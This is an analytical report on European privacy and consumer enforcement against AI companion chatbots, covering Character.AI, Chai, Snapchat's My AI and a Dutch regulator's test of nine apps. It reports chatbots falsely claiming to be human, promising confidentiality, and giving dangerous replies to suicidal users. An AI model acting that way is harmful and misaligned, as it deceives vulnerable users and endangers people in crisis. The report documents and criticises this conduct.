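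When it announced the fine, the Garante did not mention emotional dependence, self-harm, or the deaths and American lawsuits connected with Character.AI. Those deaths and lawsuits were much better documented than the reports of self-harm it had cited in the Replika decision to show how serious the missing age check was.

### A small fine

The Garante announced the fine without explaining how it had calculated the amount. The GDPR's higher maximum applies to failures in a privacy notice, so the fine was less than 1% of what the law allowed. Luka's fine was about 32 times as large. Punto Informatico called the sum paltry for a company with such ambitions, but also a concrete sign that there are limits.

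Several differences from the Replika case could explain part of the gap. The Garante made no finding on legal bases, and it credited Character Technologies with changes made during the inquiry, whereas Luka had not answered the formal charges. The company's finances may also have mattered, since it was bankrupt three months later. It is unclear which of these factors mattered most.

### The auction

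Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) on its blog. Chapter 11 is the American procedure in which a company deals with its debts under court supervision and may sell its assets. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the company offered its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations for sale or license.

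Character Technologies has two separate deals. Disney is to pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Its offer excludes user data, according to Punto Informatico's *Se un chatbot fallisce, che fine fanno le chat?*. The deal that caused the alarm is with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was incorporated in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character Technologies picked it as the opening bidder for the platform and its data.

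Character Technologies tried to keep the backers of the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs, secret. The judge, Brendan Shannon, made disclosure a condition of approving the $10 million bid, and the company then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. If another bidder had won, Smirks and Pangs would have received $350,000 in compensation, almost twice the Italian fine, which PYMNTS put at about $180,500.

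The attorneys general of 42 states objected, saying the data included the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Punto Informatico reports that the company also held location data and had privately given some users risk scores. Its *Character.AI mette all'asta le conversazioni private* and a later article report that the attorneys general feared a buyer might ignore deletion requests, resell the data or lift the restrictions on minors. They wanted any sale to exclude at least minors' chats and other sensitive data.

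Character Technologies had told users it would not sell their personal information. In court it argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of press reports. Both statements can be true, because companies often promise not to sell data but reserve the right to transfer it with the business. But the characters may have told users something different. Jones quotes one that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

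On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the new owner would run the platform and receive existing chats so that users could continue them, but would not receive the accounts of under-18s or the associated data.

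If the sale goes ahead, the new owner will receive the conversations as part of a working service, so headlines about an auction of private conversations are partly right. The company did not say whether the new owner may train other models on them. The sale still needs the court's approval. A hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and completion is expected around the end of the month. The court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to report on the risks before any data move.

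Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but it works only if the company knows which users are minors. The account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult will presumably be transferred. It seems the account of a 19-year-old whose chat history goes back to age 16 will be transferred too. The company did not say whether it would delete the data it does not transfer.

### What the GDPR says about selling conversations

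The 21 million figure covers American accounts, which the GDPR does not generally protect. But the company announced no exception for Europe, so the chats of adult users there will presumably move too, and the GDPR applies to those.

The GDPR allows a company to sell personal data, but it treats the transfer as a further use, which needs a legal basis and must be compatible with the purpose for which the seller collected the data. Buying all the shares in a company leaves the controller unchanged, but Smirks and Pangs is buying assets, so a new controller will receive the conversations.

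The company has a reasonable case for transferring ordinary messages, because users wrote them to talk to a character and the buyer will keep that character running. Legitimate interest could cover such a transfer, particularly if users get advance notice and an easy way to refuse. Using the same messages for advertising or for an unrelated model would be much harder to justify. The GDPR's test of whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose takes into account the setting in which people disclosed the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect those people.

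Sensitive messages are a bigger problem. If a user has told a character "I have stopped eating" and the context shows an illness, the transfer would realistically need explicit consent under Article 9. For that consent to be informed, users must at least know who the controller is, and nobody who confided in a character before November 2026 could have known about Smirks and Pangs. The buyer could ask users for consent when they next log in, but it would already hold their chats. It would be safer for Character Technologies to ask before the transfer and leave out the chats of anyone who does not answer.

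European users also have rights against the buyer that do not depend on the old privacy policy. Within a month of receiving their data, the buyer must tell them who it is and what it will do with the data. They can ask the buyer for a copy of their data, which should include any risk score, and in many cases can demand its deletion. Until the sale closes, they can send deletion requests to Character Technologies through its support page.

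Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the AI models are part of the sale. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it is clear how the company built the models, because the company may have had no right to collect some of the data. Similarly, in its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB expected a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer had used personal data unlawfully. The Italian decision will not help the buyer much with that check, since the Garante made no finding on the legal basis for training.

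The Garante's 120-day deadline expired around the beginning of November, when Character Technologies was already in bankruptcy. The company does not seem to have said publicly whether it reported back. The three orders are addressed to Character Technologies and probably would not automatically bind a buyer of its assets. If the new owner offers the service in Italy without an EU establishment, the Garante can open a case against it but may have to begin a new inquiry.

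## A Belgian order on training with intimate conversations

Belgium's data protection authority (APD) has ruled on whether a company may train a model on what people tell a chatbot, which the Garante never decided in its three chatbot cases. The APD's decision, published on 17 November 2026, was against an app for creating personalised chatbots. It held that the company may train its model on ordinary conversations without asking users, but needs explicit consent to use special-category data, such as a user's remarks about their health or sex life. The company did not have that consent.

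The APD did not name the app. It may be Chai, an American companion app that campaigners reported to the APD in 2023 after the suicide of a Belgian man, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Ordinary and sensitive conversations

The complainants argued that the company lacked a valid legal basis for using conversations to train and run its chatbots. The APD's Litigation Chamber, which decides disputes, considered the ordinary and sensitive data in the conversations separately.

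For ordinary data, the APD accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. It considered improving the model to make replies more coherent and conversations more relevant both legitimate and necessary. It also held that chatbot users can reasonably expect this, and that the company had safeguards in place. The APD's announcement did not list the safeguards, so other companies cannot tell how much the decision depended on them.

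This part of the order will not have surprised Belgian lawyers. Wery (2024) had already written, in *L’intérêt légitime peut-il fonder la licéité d’un modèle mathématique ou d’une IA ?*, that a company can rely on legitimate interest to develop a model with personal data. EU governments want to add an article on AI to the GDPR that would set much the same rule. Companies would still have to pass a strict test and respect people's right to object, according to *RGPD et IA* (Fernandez, 2026).

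The argument about users' expectations is the weakest step in the APD's reasoning. The APD also found that the company had not been open enough about how it used either kind of data, so the APD expected users to foresee something the company had not properly explained. The two findings are compatible because the test is what a reasonable user would foresee, but most of the young French people surveyed for the CNIL did not know what happens to their data.

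The APD required explicit consent for training on sensitive data because legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9. It announced no such finding about the chatbot's replies, so it is still unsettled whether a company needs explicit consent just to reply.

### The complaints against Chai

Chai lets users design a chatbot by giving it a name, a description, a conversational style and a "memory" of lasting details, and then share it with other users. In *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) reported that the company ranked the most popular chatbots by user engagement and average conversation length. They also quoted an October 2022 interview in which a co-founder said Chai had about 100,000 users a day, "mostly teenagers", and 300 million messages a month.

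In spring 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* and other media reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after long conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on Chai. The link to the chatbot comes from his widow, who blamed the conversations. Dewitte and De Ketelaere wrote that Eliza had encouraged the suicide, but they relied on press articles, which cannot establish how much the conversations contributed to his death.

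Chai responded to the publicity by adding a crisis feature. Its chief executive sent journalists at Vice a picture of a chatbot answering a question about suicide with a helpline. When the journalists tested the app, they could still get very harmful content about suicide from it. Their test is better evidence about the product than the reports on the death, because it does not depend on reconstructing one man's state of mind.

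Dewitte and De Ketelaere filed their complaint with the APD on 15 April 2023. Much of it resembles the Garante's case against Replika, which they cited repeatedly. Chai's privacy policy listed several legal bases without linking them to particular uses, and did not mention that the company processed conversations. Both app stores rated Chai for people over 17, but the app did not check ages and only asked users to confirm that they were adults when a conversation turned sexual. In one test, a chatbot did not change its behaviour after the user said they were 13.

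The complaint also contained a legal argument about psychological harm. Dewitte and De Ketelaere argued that the GDPR's duties on accountability and design require a company to identify the risks of its data use, including physical and moral harm as well as loss of privacy. They said Chai should therefore have assessed the risks with psychologists, ethicists and a sample of its users, ideally including minors. They read the GDPR as requiring such an assessment for every use of data, which goes further than its text. But their argument about Chai did not depend on that reading, because Chai combined new technology with the data of vulnerable people, two of the criteria authorities use to identify high-risk processing.

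The campaign group SAICC wants stricter enforcement of privacy and consumer rules on companion chatbots. Its *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), filed with the Belgian economy ministry on 3 June, treated Chai as an unsafe product. It argued that realistic conversations lead users to form emotional bonds, even unintentionally, and so expose them to dependence and manipulation. SAICC also considered it a misleading trade practice that Chai advertised its chatbots as friends without adequately warning of sexual, false or violent messages.

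The consumer complaint fits the reported harm better. Belgian law requires producers to market only reasonably safe products, so SAICC did not have to show that the harm came from the use of personal data. It asked for an investigation and for measures by the economy minister.

### Is the app Chai?

Several details suggest that the app is Chai. The APD described an app for personalised chatbots and a single complaint with more than one complainant, which matches the complaint by Dewitte and De Ketelaere. The main allegation, that there was no legal basis for using conversations, is also the same.

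Another clue comes from *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*, a summary by the law firm act legal. It describes an investigation into a conversational app from an American company, which changed its privacy practices and appointed a representative in the EU. The app in the November decision had also updated its privacy policy during the proceedings. But the law firm did not name the company either, and Chai is not the only American app with personalised chatbots. Dewitte and De Ketelaere also did not list Article 9 among the alleged breaches, although the APD's decision depends on it. This does not rule Chai out, because an authority can go beyond a complaint, and they had invited the APD to do so.

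If the app is Chai, the APD took 43 months to publish a decision, and most of the harms in the two complaints led to no finding that it announced:

| Subject | Privacy complaint, April 2023 | Consumer complaint, June 2023 | APD's announcement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | No legal basis | – | Lawful for ordinary data, unlawful for sensitive data |
| Information for users | Inadequate privacy policy | No adequate warning of risks | Not transparent enough about data use |
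| Minors and sexual content | No age check, no valid parental consent | Minors have free access | No finding |
| Encouragement of suicide | Risks not assessed | Unsafe product | No finding |
| Emotional dependence | – | Unsafe for vulnerable users | No finding |
| Advertising trackers | No consent | – | No finding |

The lack of a finding on risk assessment matters most, because that part of the privacy complaint could have made the company examine how its chatbots respond to suicidal users. The order on training will not do that, since a company could obtain explicit consent from every user without changing its chatbots' replies.

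### Sorting free conversation

The APD's distinction is clear in principle, but people do not sort their messages by it. In one conversation, a user may ask for a recipe, mention a new medicine and return to the recipe.

A company could use software to flag messages about sensitive subjects and exclude them from training. At the scale Chai's co-founder described, even a good filter would miss many sensitive messages. If 5% of 300 million monthly messages contained sensitive data and the filter caught 95% of those, it would miss 750,000 every month. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary messages, it would remove 14.25 million of them.

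These rates are invented, but they show that discarding ordinary messages by mistake would do the company little harm. It would still have about 270 million of them, so it could use a much stricter filter. It could also discard the whole conversation when one message is flagged. Doing so would catch more of the messages that reveal an illness only in context, and would make it easier for the company to show that it had separated sensitive data from the rest.

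The APD counts data as sensitive if they allow someone to infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs. In a brochure that PPC Land describes, the authority warned that AI can derive health conditions and emotional states from indirect sources such as purchases or tone of voice. A chatbot's records contain much more detail than a list of purchases. Someone who never names an illness may still reveal it over three months by mentioning cancelled plans and poor sleep and asking about hospital visiting hours, even if no single message reveals it.

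If every possible inference counted, almost any long chat history would be sensitive, and the APD's permission to train on ordinary conversations would cover very little. The authority must have had a narrower standard in mind, but it did not explain that standard in its announcement.

Role-play is hard to classify for another reason. A user who writes as a lovesick vampire is not describing their own love life, although their choice of stories may reveal their sexual orientation. Dewitte and De Ketelaere found that users had set up many Chai chatbots for erotic role-play. A strict filter on such an app could remove much of the text the company most wants to train on, so the company has a reason to choose a lax one.

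The filter itself also processes special-category data. Article 9 contains no general exception for protective measures, even though it would be perverse to forbid a check whose only purpose is to protect users.

The safest solution is to train only on the conversations of users who have explicitly agreed to the use of their sensitive data. The company then does not need to sort the users' own data, but it gives up the freedom that the APD allowed it for ordinary conversations. It would still need to filter out what users write about other people, because a user can consent to training on messages about their own depression but not about a friend's.

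A company can apply the distinction in practice if it accepts losing a large amount of harmless text. The distinction does not reliably keep every intimate detail out of a model when the company wants to train on nearly everything else.

Excluding sensitive conversations has a drawback for vulnerable users too, because a company could learn from those conversations how its chatbot fails people in distress. The company can partly replace them with conversations from users who agreed to their use or with examples written by clinicians. Article 9 also does not stop it from testing the chatbot with invented users.

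### When users volunteer sensitive facts

The Replika case left open Luka's argument that users who spontaneously mention their health or sex life thereby give explicit consent.

Luka's position has some merit. Users choose whether to tell a chatbot about an illness, and typing a sentence about it is more deliberate than ticking a box under a privacy policy that few people read. They also obviously want the software to process the sentence. Requiring a separate declaration can therefore look like a formality.

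A user who mentions an illness to a chatbot wants a reply, and has not agreed to let the company train a model on the message. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed and specific to a purpose, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. It is unclear how anyone would withdraw consent that consisted of mentioning an illness. Dewitte and De Ketelaere cited EDPB guidance that simply using a service does not count as an active choice. That guidance concerns ordinary consent, while Article 9 also requires an express statement of agreement. If disclosure were enough, the word "explicit" would add nothing, because typing any message would count as consent to its use.

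Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It could cover an illness that a user mentions in the public description of a chatbot they share. Private conversations do not qualify, even if the user started them freely.

The APD's decision implies that the authority rejects Luka's argument, at least for training. Users had presumably typed the sensitive data into the app themselves, yet the APD found that the company had no explicit consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that a Cologne court also relied on Article 9 when it restricted Snap's use of chats with its My AI chatbot for advertising.

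Companion apps also invite the disclosures that Luka called spontaneous. SAICC's *Companionship without privacy* quotes Replika's promise that it is "always here to listen and talk" and Chai's description of itself as "a platform for AI friendship". Some characters deny being software. The legal scholar Andelka Phillips wrote in *The Ticker Tape* that a Character.AI character answered "Yes, I am" when Phillips asked it in November 2026 whether it was human. Most users know they are talking to software, but the APD's conditions for consent allow little confusion. In a case about the data broker Infobel, the APD held that people must know who is processing their data for their consent to be informed.

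To make a valid request for consent, the company would ask users in a separate question, before their first conversation, whether it may train its model on what they say about health, sex or religion. Users who refuse would keep the service. Asking during a conversation about self-harm would be worse, because a person in crisis cannot properly weigh the question and may take it as a sign to stop talking.

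Consent would not restrict what the model learns. The APD accepted making conversations more relevant as a legitimate aim for processing ordinary data, but what users find relevant can be hard to distinguish from what keeps them talking. A company that ranks chatbots by conversation length, as Chai did in 2023, has a commercial reason to treat the two as the same.

### The penalty and the time to appeal

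The APD reprimanded the company and gave it four months to bring its training on sensitive data into line with the GDPR and explain that training properly to users. If it misses the deadline, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two infringements, or €730,000 in total for a full year's delay. The APD has set higher rates before, such as €5,000 a day in a 2024 case against the company Freedelity, according to DataGuidance's *Belgium*.

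The APD announced no fine or ban. It considered the steps the company had already taken and wanted to let the company continue them. Dewitte and De Ketelaere had asked for much more in Chai's case, including at least a temporary restriction and a fine that reflected the risks to minors.

The announced order also does not mention deleting the sensitive data already used or retraining the model. In 2025 the same authority reprimanded the city of Antwerp over a pilot project that monitored noise with voiceprints, and ordered the city to delete the data (Belgian DPA, 2026). Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, authorities can order the deletion of a model in serious cases, if that is proportionate. Without such an order, the company may be able to keep the benefit of its unlawful training.

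The parties have 30 days to appeal, which gives them until 17 December 2026 if counted from the day of publication. Appeals against the APD go to the Market Court in Brussels, which can be strict about complaints organised by campaigners. In March 2025 it found that the privacy group NOYB had abused its rights by orchestrating complaints about cookie banners, according to CADE Project's *Belgium’s data Protection Authority Dismisses Complaints Filed by NOYB*. If the decision stems from Dewitte and De Ketelaere's complaint against Chai, that objection would be harder to raise, because they filed in their own names.

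## Snapchat's My AI in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands

My AI is the chatbot inside Snapchat, a messaging app with many teenage users. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, threatened to stop My AI over a poor impact assessment. In Germany, a federation of consumer organisations won a judgment against the use of My AI chats for advertising. In the Netherlands, a foundation is suing Snapchat's American maker, Snap, over the app's addictive design. The foundation has separately warned that children may become dependent on My AI.

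### What My AI does and who uses it

Snap first considered a feature like My AI in January 2023. It built the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT models and launched it to subscribers of Snapchat+, the paid version, on 27 February, then to all British users on 19 April. My AI appeared at the top of users' list of chats with friends, and only subscribers could remove it. These details come from the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which closed the British case.

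My AI is a general chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but an internal Snap document called it an "AI best friend", and *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (2025), a study of adolescents' emotional reactions to it, describes it as designed to meet young people's need for social support. Users can give it a name and a personality. It keeps summaries of earlier conversations, which Snap calls "Memories". Unlike Snapchat's disappearing messages, chats with My AI remain until the user deletes them.

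Snap's software also checks messages for signs that a user might want to buy something. If it finds any, Snap sends the message to Microsoft with the user's age group, an identifier and other details, and Microsoft supplies an advertisement to include in My AI's reply. To check for these signs, the software has to process even a message such as "I have stopped eating", which may not lead to an advertisement.

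When only subscribers had My AI, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of its daily users in Britain, compared with 25.5% of all daily active subscribers. This suggests that teenagers were keener on it than adults. After the full release, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 13% of My AI's monthly users.

### Five impact assessments in Britain

Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March 2023, when subscribers were already using My AI. They met on 20 April, the day after the full release. The ICO then asked for the impact assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and handed over all four existing versions only after a formal demand.

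Each version rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it as "accepted". Snap had launched My AI without the consultation that the law requires when a high risk remains.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally found that Snap had breached the rules on impact assessments and prior consultation, and proposed to ban the use of British users' data for My AI until Snap had produced a satisfactory assessment. That would have taken the chatbot offline in a country where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The ICO's main objections were that:

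- Snap had not properly assessed the risks of advertising to teenagers or of using special-category data on a large scale;
- it had not considered that teenagers might fail to understand what happens to their data;
- the first two versions contained no specific safeguards for teenagers, although Snap had written that the risks were "compounded" for them;
- Snap had removed a warning against sharing sensitive information from the notice that users see before their first chat, without explaining why.

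Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November, less than seven weeks later. It was much more detailed and tested My AI against all 15 principles of the ICO's code on services for children. It covered risks including unsuitable content and advertisements, profiling and plagiarised homework. Snap also recognised that teenagers might rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support, "potentially leading to isolation or loneliness".

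The legally required impact assessment therefore included emotional dependence, in line with the ICO's view that such an assessment must cover any harm the data use may cause. The Garante announced no finding on this point in its Italian cases.

The safeguards that Snap described for teenagers were more modest:

- My AI receives an instruction to answer under-18s in a way that suits their age. Snap uses the lower of the age a user gave and the age its software infers.
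- The notice before the first chat tells teenagers to ask an adult if they are unsure about an answer.
- Parents can see whether their child uses My AI and, since early 2024, can turn it off.
- My AI refuses to write school essays.

Certain words also trigger self-help resources for users of any age. But the published list of controls includes one specifically for homework and none for emotional reliance, such as a limit on long conversations. Snap concluded that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with older online services such as search engines, an odd expectation for a product conceived as a best friend. The ICO declined to endorse that conclusion, but it only had to decide whether Snap had considered the question.

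### How the British case ended

The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without a penalty. It found that the fifth assessment complied with the law, so there was no reason to order another. It made no final finding on whether the first four had breached the rules on impact assessments.

The ICO also dropped the charge about consultation. A senior Snap executive had testified that the company considered the remaining risk to teenagers "medium", and that staff had entered "high" by mistake and copied it into later versions. The ICO remarked that such an important error had gone unnoticed four times in a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation.

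Stephen Almond, the director responsible, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry". The ICO (2024) told companies that develop or use generative AI not to ignore data protection risks, and said it would keep monitoring My AI. Less helpfully, other companies could also conclude that they can correct an assessment after launch without being fined, as Snap did almost nine months after releasing My AI. However, the ICO had threatened to take the product offline.

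*Snap My AI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that the ICO did not examine whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. For example, the ICO recorded which legal bases Snap relied on but did not check whether they were valid, which was the issue in the German case.

### Why a consumer federation could sue

The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv) is the umbrella organisation of Germany's 16 regional consumer centres and 29 other associations. Article 80 of the GDPR lets member states allow non-profit bodies to act against data protection breaches without a mandate from any user. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a consumer association can sue on this basis under German law, in a case vzbv had brought against Meta.

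Going to court avoids the problem that undid the Italian fine against OpenAI. The one-stop-shop divides cases among data protection authorities but does not bind courts, so vzbv did not need to wait for Snap's lead authority. A consumer group cannot fine a company, but it can ask a court to ban a practice and set penalties for breaking the ban.

vzbv sent Snap a warning letter on 24 October 2023, according to the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*. That was less than three weeks after the British notice. The Cologne Regional Court ruled almost three years later, on 17 September 2026, and upheld the claim in full.

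### The Cologne judgment

The main dispute was about the notice shown before the first chat. In the version that the Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026) reproduces, Snap wrote that My AI could use what people told it, both to improve Snap's products and to personalise their experience, including advertisements. Users had to tap "Okay" to continue.

Snap argued that it used only non-sensitive data, and that users who shared sensitive facts against its advice were forcing them on the company. de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog, sets out why the court disagreed:

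- **Unasked-for data.** Article 9 applies whether or not a company wants sensitive data. The court found no support for a requirement of intent in the text of the law or in the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.
- **Snap's advice.** Snap had advised against sharing sensitive information on a subpage of its privacy hub. Most users would never see it, and My AI opened by inviting "all sorts of questions".
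- **Consent.** Tapping "Okay" was not consent, and Snap had not even claimed to have the explicit consent that Article 9 requires.
- **Legitimate interest.** This basis cannot replace explicit consent, even if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together. Snap had also failed to tell users which interest it was pursuing, and the court doubted that any such interest would outweigh those of such young users.

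The judgment is stricter than the Belgian order on training, which let a company use ordinary messages without consent. However, the purposes differ, and users can more easily expect a chatbot to learn from their chats than to use those chats to advertise to them.

Snap's defence also fits poorly with what it had told the ICO. In its fifth British assessment, Snap judged it "probable" that My AI would process special-category data and cited explicit consent as one possible justification. The problem remains even if the German case concerned only advertising, because Snap told the Cologne court that it used people's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement and which one, so its software had to process sensitive messages too.

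The British and German cases also differ on which company is responsible. The ICO accepted that Snap Inc., the American parent, was the only controller. vzbv had sued only the London subsidiary, Snap Group Limited, which contracts with German users. The court held that this company was at least jointly responsible, because its terms of service gave it extensive rights to use people's data. If the court had followed the ICO, the claim about My AI would probably have failed.

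Two further orders concern Snapchat as a whole. Snap had preselected three advertising options, including one that lets it use advertisers' lists of people. The *Anlage zur Klage gegen Snap Group Limited* (2024), an annex to vzbv's claim, reproduces the options. Snap described the ticked boxes as a way to object, but the court held that preselected boxes are not consent. Snap had also preselected alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. *LG Köln*, by the lawyer Föhlisch, explains that the court prohibited this under youth protection and gambling law. Snap said it had never shown minors such advertisements, but the court considered this irrelevant.

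Each breach of the orders can cost Snap up to €250,000. In mid-October the judgment was not yet final, and Snap planned to challenge it (Hesse, 2026, *Landgericht Köln*). It is not publicly known whether Snap has appealed. In the meantime, vzbv can enforce the orders if it provides €20,000 in security. Snap may still use My AI to answer users, and could use their chats for advertising if they explicitly agreed.

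In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), Ramona Pop, the head of vzbv, argues that My AI poses as a friend and builds trust that tempts users to reveal sensitive information. The court took up part of this psychological argument, since the invitation to ask anything and the users' youth both helped persuade it that sensitive data would reach the chatbot. But the legal wrong was the use of the data, and the court's reason for prohibiting it did not depend on whether users were happy.

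### What SOMI demands

SOMI, a Dutch foundation that brings collective lawsuits over privacy and consumer rights, has addressed emotional dependence much more directly. Its *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, published on 28 October 2026, describes a 13-year-old who tells My AI about a broken friendship. SOMI argues that companies must do more than warn such users. It relies on the GDPR for the child's data and on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) for dependence. The DSA requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors' well-being. SOMI acknowledges that evidence about other chatbots does not prove that My AI is harmful.

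On 5 June 2026 SOMI summoned Snap Inc. and two subsidiaries before the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of everyone in the Netherlands who has used Snapchat since 25 May 2018. The lawsuit concerns addictive design, illegal activity such as grooming and drug dealing, and targeted advertising. SOMI wants the court to order effective age checks and a ban on addictive features, such as endless scrolling and "streaks", which count the consecutive days on which two users have sent each other pictures. The official extract, SOMI's *Uittreksel ex artikel 1018c lid 2 Rv* (2026), mentions My AI only in a list of Snapchat's features, and none of the orders SOMI seeks is specifically about the chatbot.

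SOMI claims that Snapchat's addictive design breaches the DSA, the EU's AI Act, Dutch tort law and several parts of the GDPR, including the fairness principle and data protection by design. If the court accepted the GDPR claims, users could argue that a chatbot designed to keep them talking also breaches the GDPR.

SOMI also counts anxiety, depression, sleep problems and, in some cases, self-harm as damage for which Snap must pay. It demands €1,000 for each person who used Snapchat as a minor before 25 August 2023, €500 for minors who joined later and €750 for adults. Even at €500 each, the lowest amount, Snapchat's 6.8 million monthly users in the Netherlands would be owed €3.4 billion, compared with Snap's worldwide revenue of almost $6 billion in 2025.

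Flat rates work well for a loss that everyone shares, such as losing control of personal data, but poorly for psychological harm, because a teenager who harmed himself would receive the same sum as one who merely disliked the advertisements. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that claimants can get compensation for a GDPR breach only if they show that it caused actual damage. SOMI has asked the court hearing its case to assess the damages in separate proceedings if it rejects fixed sums.

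A second foundation, SMC, has brought a mass claim against Snap. It cites internal emails in which Snap staff called streaks "unintentionally addictive", as DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in September. SOMI has sent Snap a formal warning letter in France, according to MLex's *Snapchat faces Dutch class action over online safety, data concerns* (2026).

### The three routes compared

| | Britain | Germany | Netherlands |
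|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The ICO | vzbv, a consumer federation | SOMI, a foundation |
| Duration | 11 months from investigation to decision | Almost 35 months from warning letter to judgment | Six months so far |
| Result | New impact assessment, clearer notice, parental switch | Ban on using chats for advertising without explicit consent, not yet final | None yet |
| Role of psychological harm | A risk that Snap had to assess | A motive for the claim | Part of the damages claimed, but not for My AI |

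The ICO was fastest partly because it asked for a written risk assessment, which Snap could produce in a few weeks. Outsiders can read the ICO's partly redacted decision but not the assessment, so they cannot judge how seriously Snap took the risk of loneliness. The German case took three times as long, but it produced a reasoned ruling on consent that other consumer groups can cite unless a higher court overturns it.

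Only the Dutch case could bring users money. If SOMI wanted to extend it to My AI, the British decision would be useful evidence, because it shows that by November 2023 Snap had identified emotional reliance as a risk to teenagers. SOMI would still have to show that My AI had harmed them.

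## Authorities that test and warn without punishing

Britain's ICO dealt with emotional reliance on My AI only because Snap had to assess the risk in writing. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested chatbots itself and in February 2025 published results for nine companion and mental-health apps. It concluded that such apps are generally not transparent or reliable enough, and are risky when a user is in crisis. It did not fine anyone, order any changes or name the apps.

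### The AP's second job

The AP, the Dutch data protection authority, enforces the GDPR, and since January 2023 it has also coordinated the oversight of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. A separate department does this work and publishes reports on risks to individuals and groups, such as the *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024). The chatbot test was part of the fourth edition. According to its summary of that edition, *In het kort* (2025), the AP writes the reports every six months to inform people and put issues on the political agenda.

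Because of its coordinating role, the AP did not have to allege a breach of the GDPR. It could ask whether a chatbot's reply was dangerous without working out who the controller was or which article applied. The Garante, by contrast, had to treat Replika's sexual replies to minors as a problem of surplus data and missing safeguards. But the coordinating role does not give the AP power to fine a company or change a product, so it would have to open an ordinary GDPR case to do either. The Netherlands had also not yet chosen a regulator for the EU's AI Act when the test came out, according to DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025).

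### What the AP tested and found

The nine apps were among the most popular in the app stores, where companies offered them as virtual friends, therapists or life coaches, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025). The AP tested them in three areas: transparency and consistency, responses to mental health problems, and crises.

On transparency, it found that the apps did not make it clear enough that users were talking to AI. It cites an English-language conversation from 21 October 2024 with a "therapist" on a companion app. When the tester asked whether it was a person, the chatbot replied, "Yep 100% real live person." When asked whether it was an AI chatbot, it said no. This is worse than a missing label, because the tester had asked twice and anyone talking to a supposed therapist has good reason to want the truth.

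In conversations about mental health problems, the chatbots missed nuances and gave inappropriate and sometimes dangerous replies. Their answers were also worse in Dutch than in English. The AP partly blamed language models trained mainly on English text. That is plausible, but testing the finished apps can't confirm it.

For crises, the AP used messages in which the user hinted at a crisis in words, hinted at it through an action, or stated it explicitly. In invented examples, a user might write that nobody would miss them, mention giving away a beloved pet, or say that they want to die. The AP recorded whether the chatbots referred the user to a source of help, and they hardly ever referred users to official ones.

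The finding that made headlines was that the apps can be addictive, but addictiveness was not one of the three areas the AP tested. The AP pointed instead to features that keep users online and to commercial pressure. Some companies sell extras such as outfits for an avatar, and some therapy apps put up a paywall in the middle of a conversation. Such a paywall is troubling even if no one becomes addicted, because it charges people to continue when they may be most upset. The AP examined the apps but did not follow their users over time, and its summary describes dependence as something that may develop.

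### How far to trust the results

The summary omits how many times the AP sent each message, and a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. If an app refers suicidal users to a helpline in seven conversations out of ten, a single test would record a failure 30% of the time and would be a poor basis for judging that app.

The test is decent evidence about popular apps as a group in late 2024, but weak evidence about any one of them. If the AP recorded one result for each combination of nine apps and three kinds of message, it had 27 results. If every chatbot had made a referral 70% of the time, about 19 of those results would have been positive, which is too many to describe as "hardly ever".

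Two testers counting referrals would rarely disagree about the result, but the count measures only part of a good reply. A chatbot could give a helpline number and then write something harmful, much as Chai still produced harmful content about suicide after its maker added a crisis feature. Judging whether a reply to a depressed user is "inappropriate" takes more expertise, and the summary does not say who made that judgment or by what criteria.

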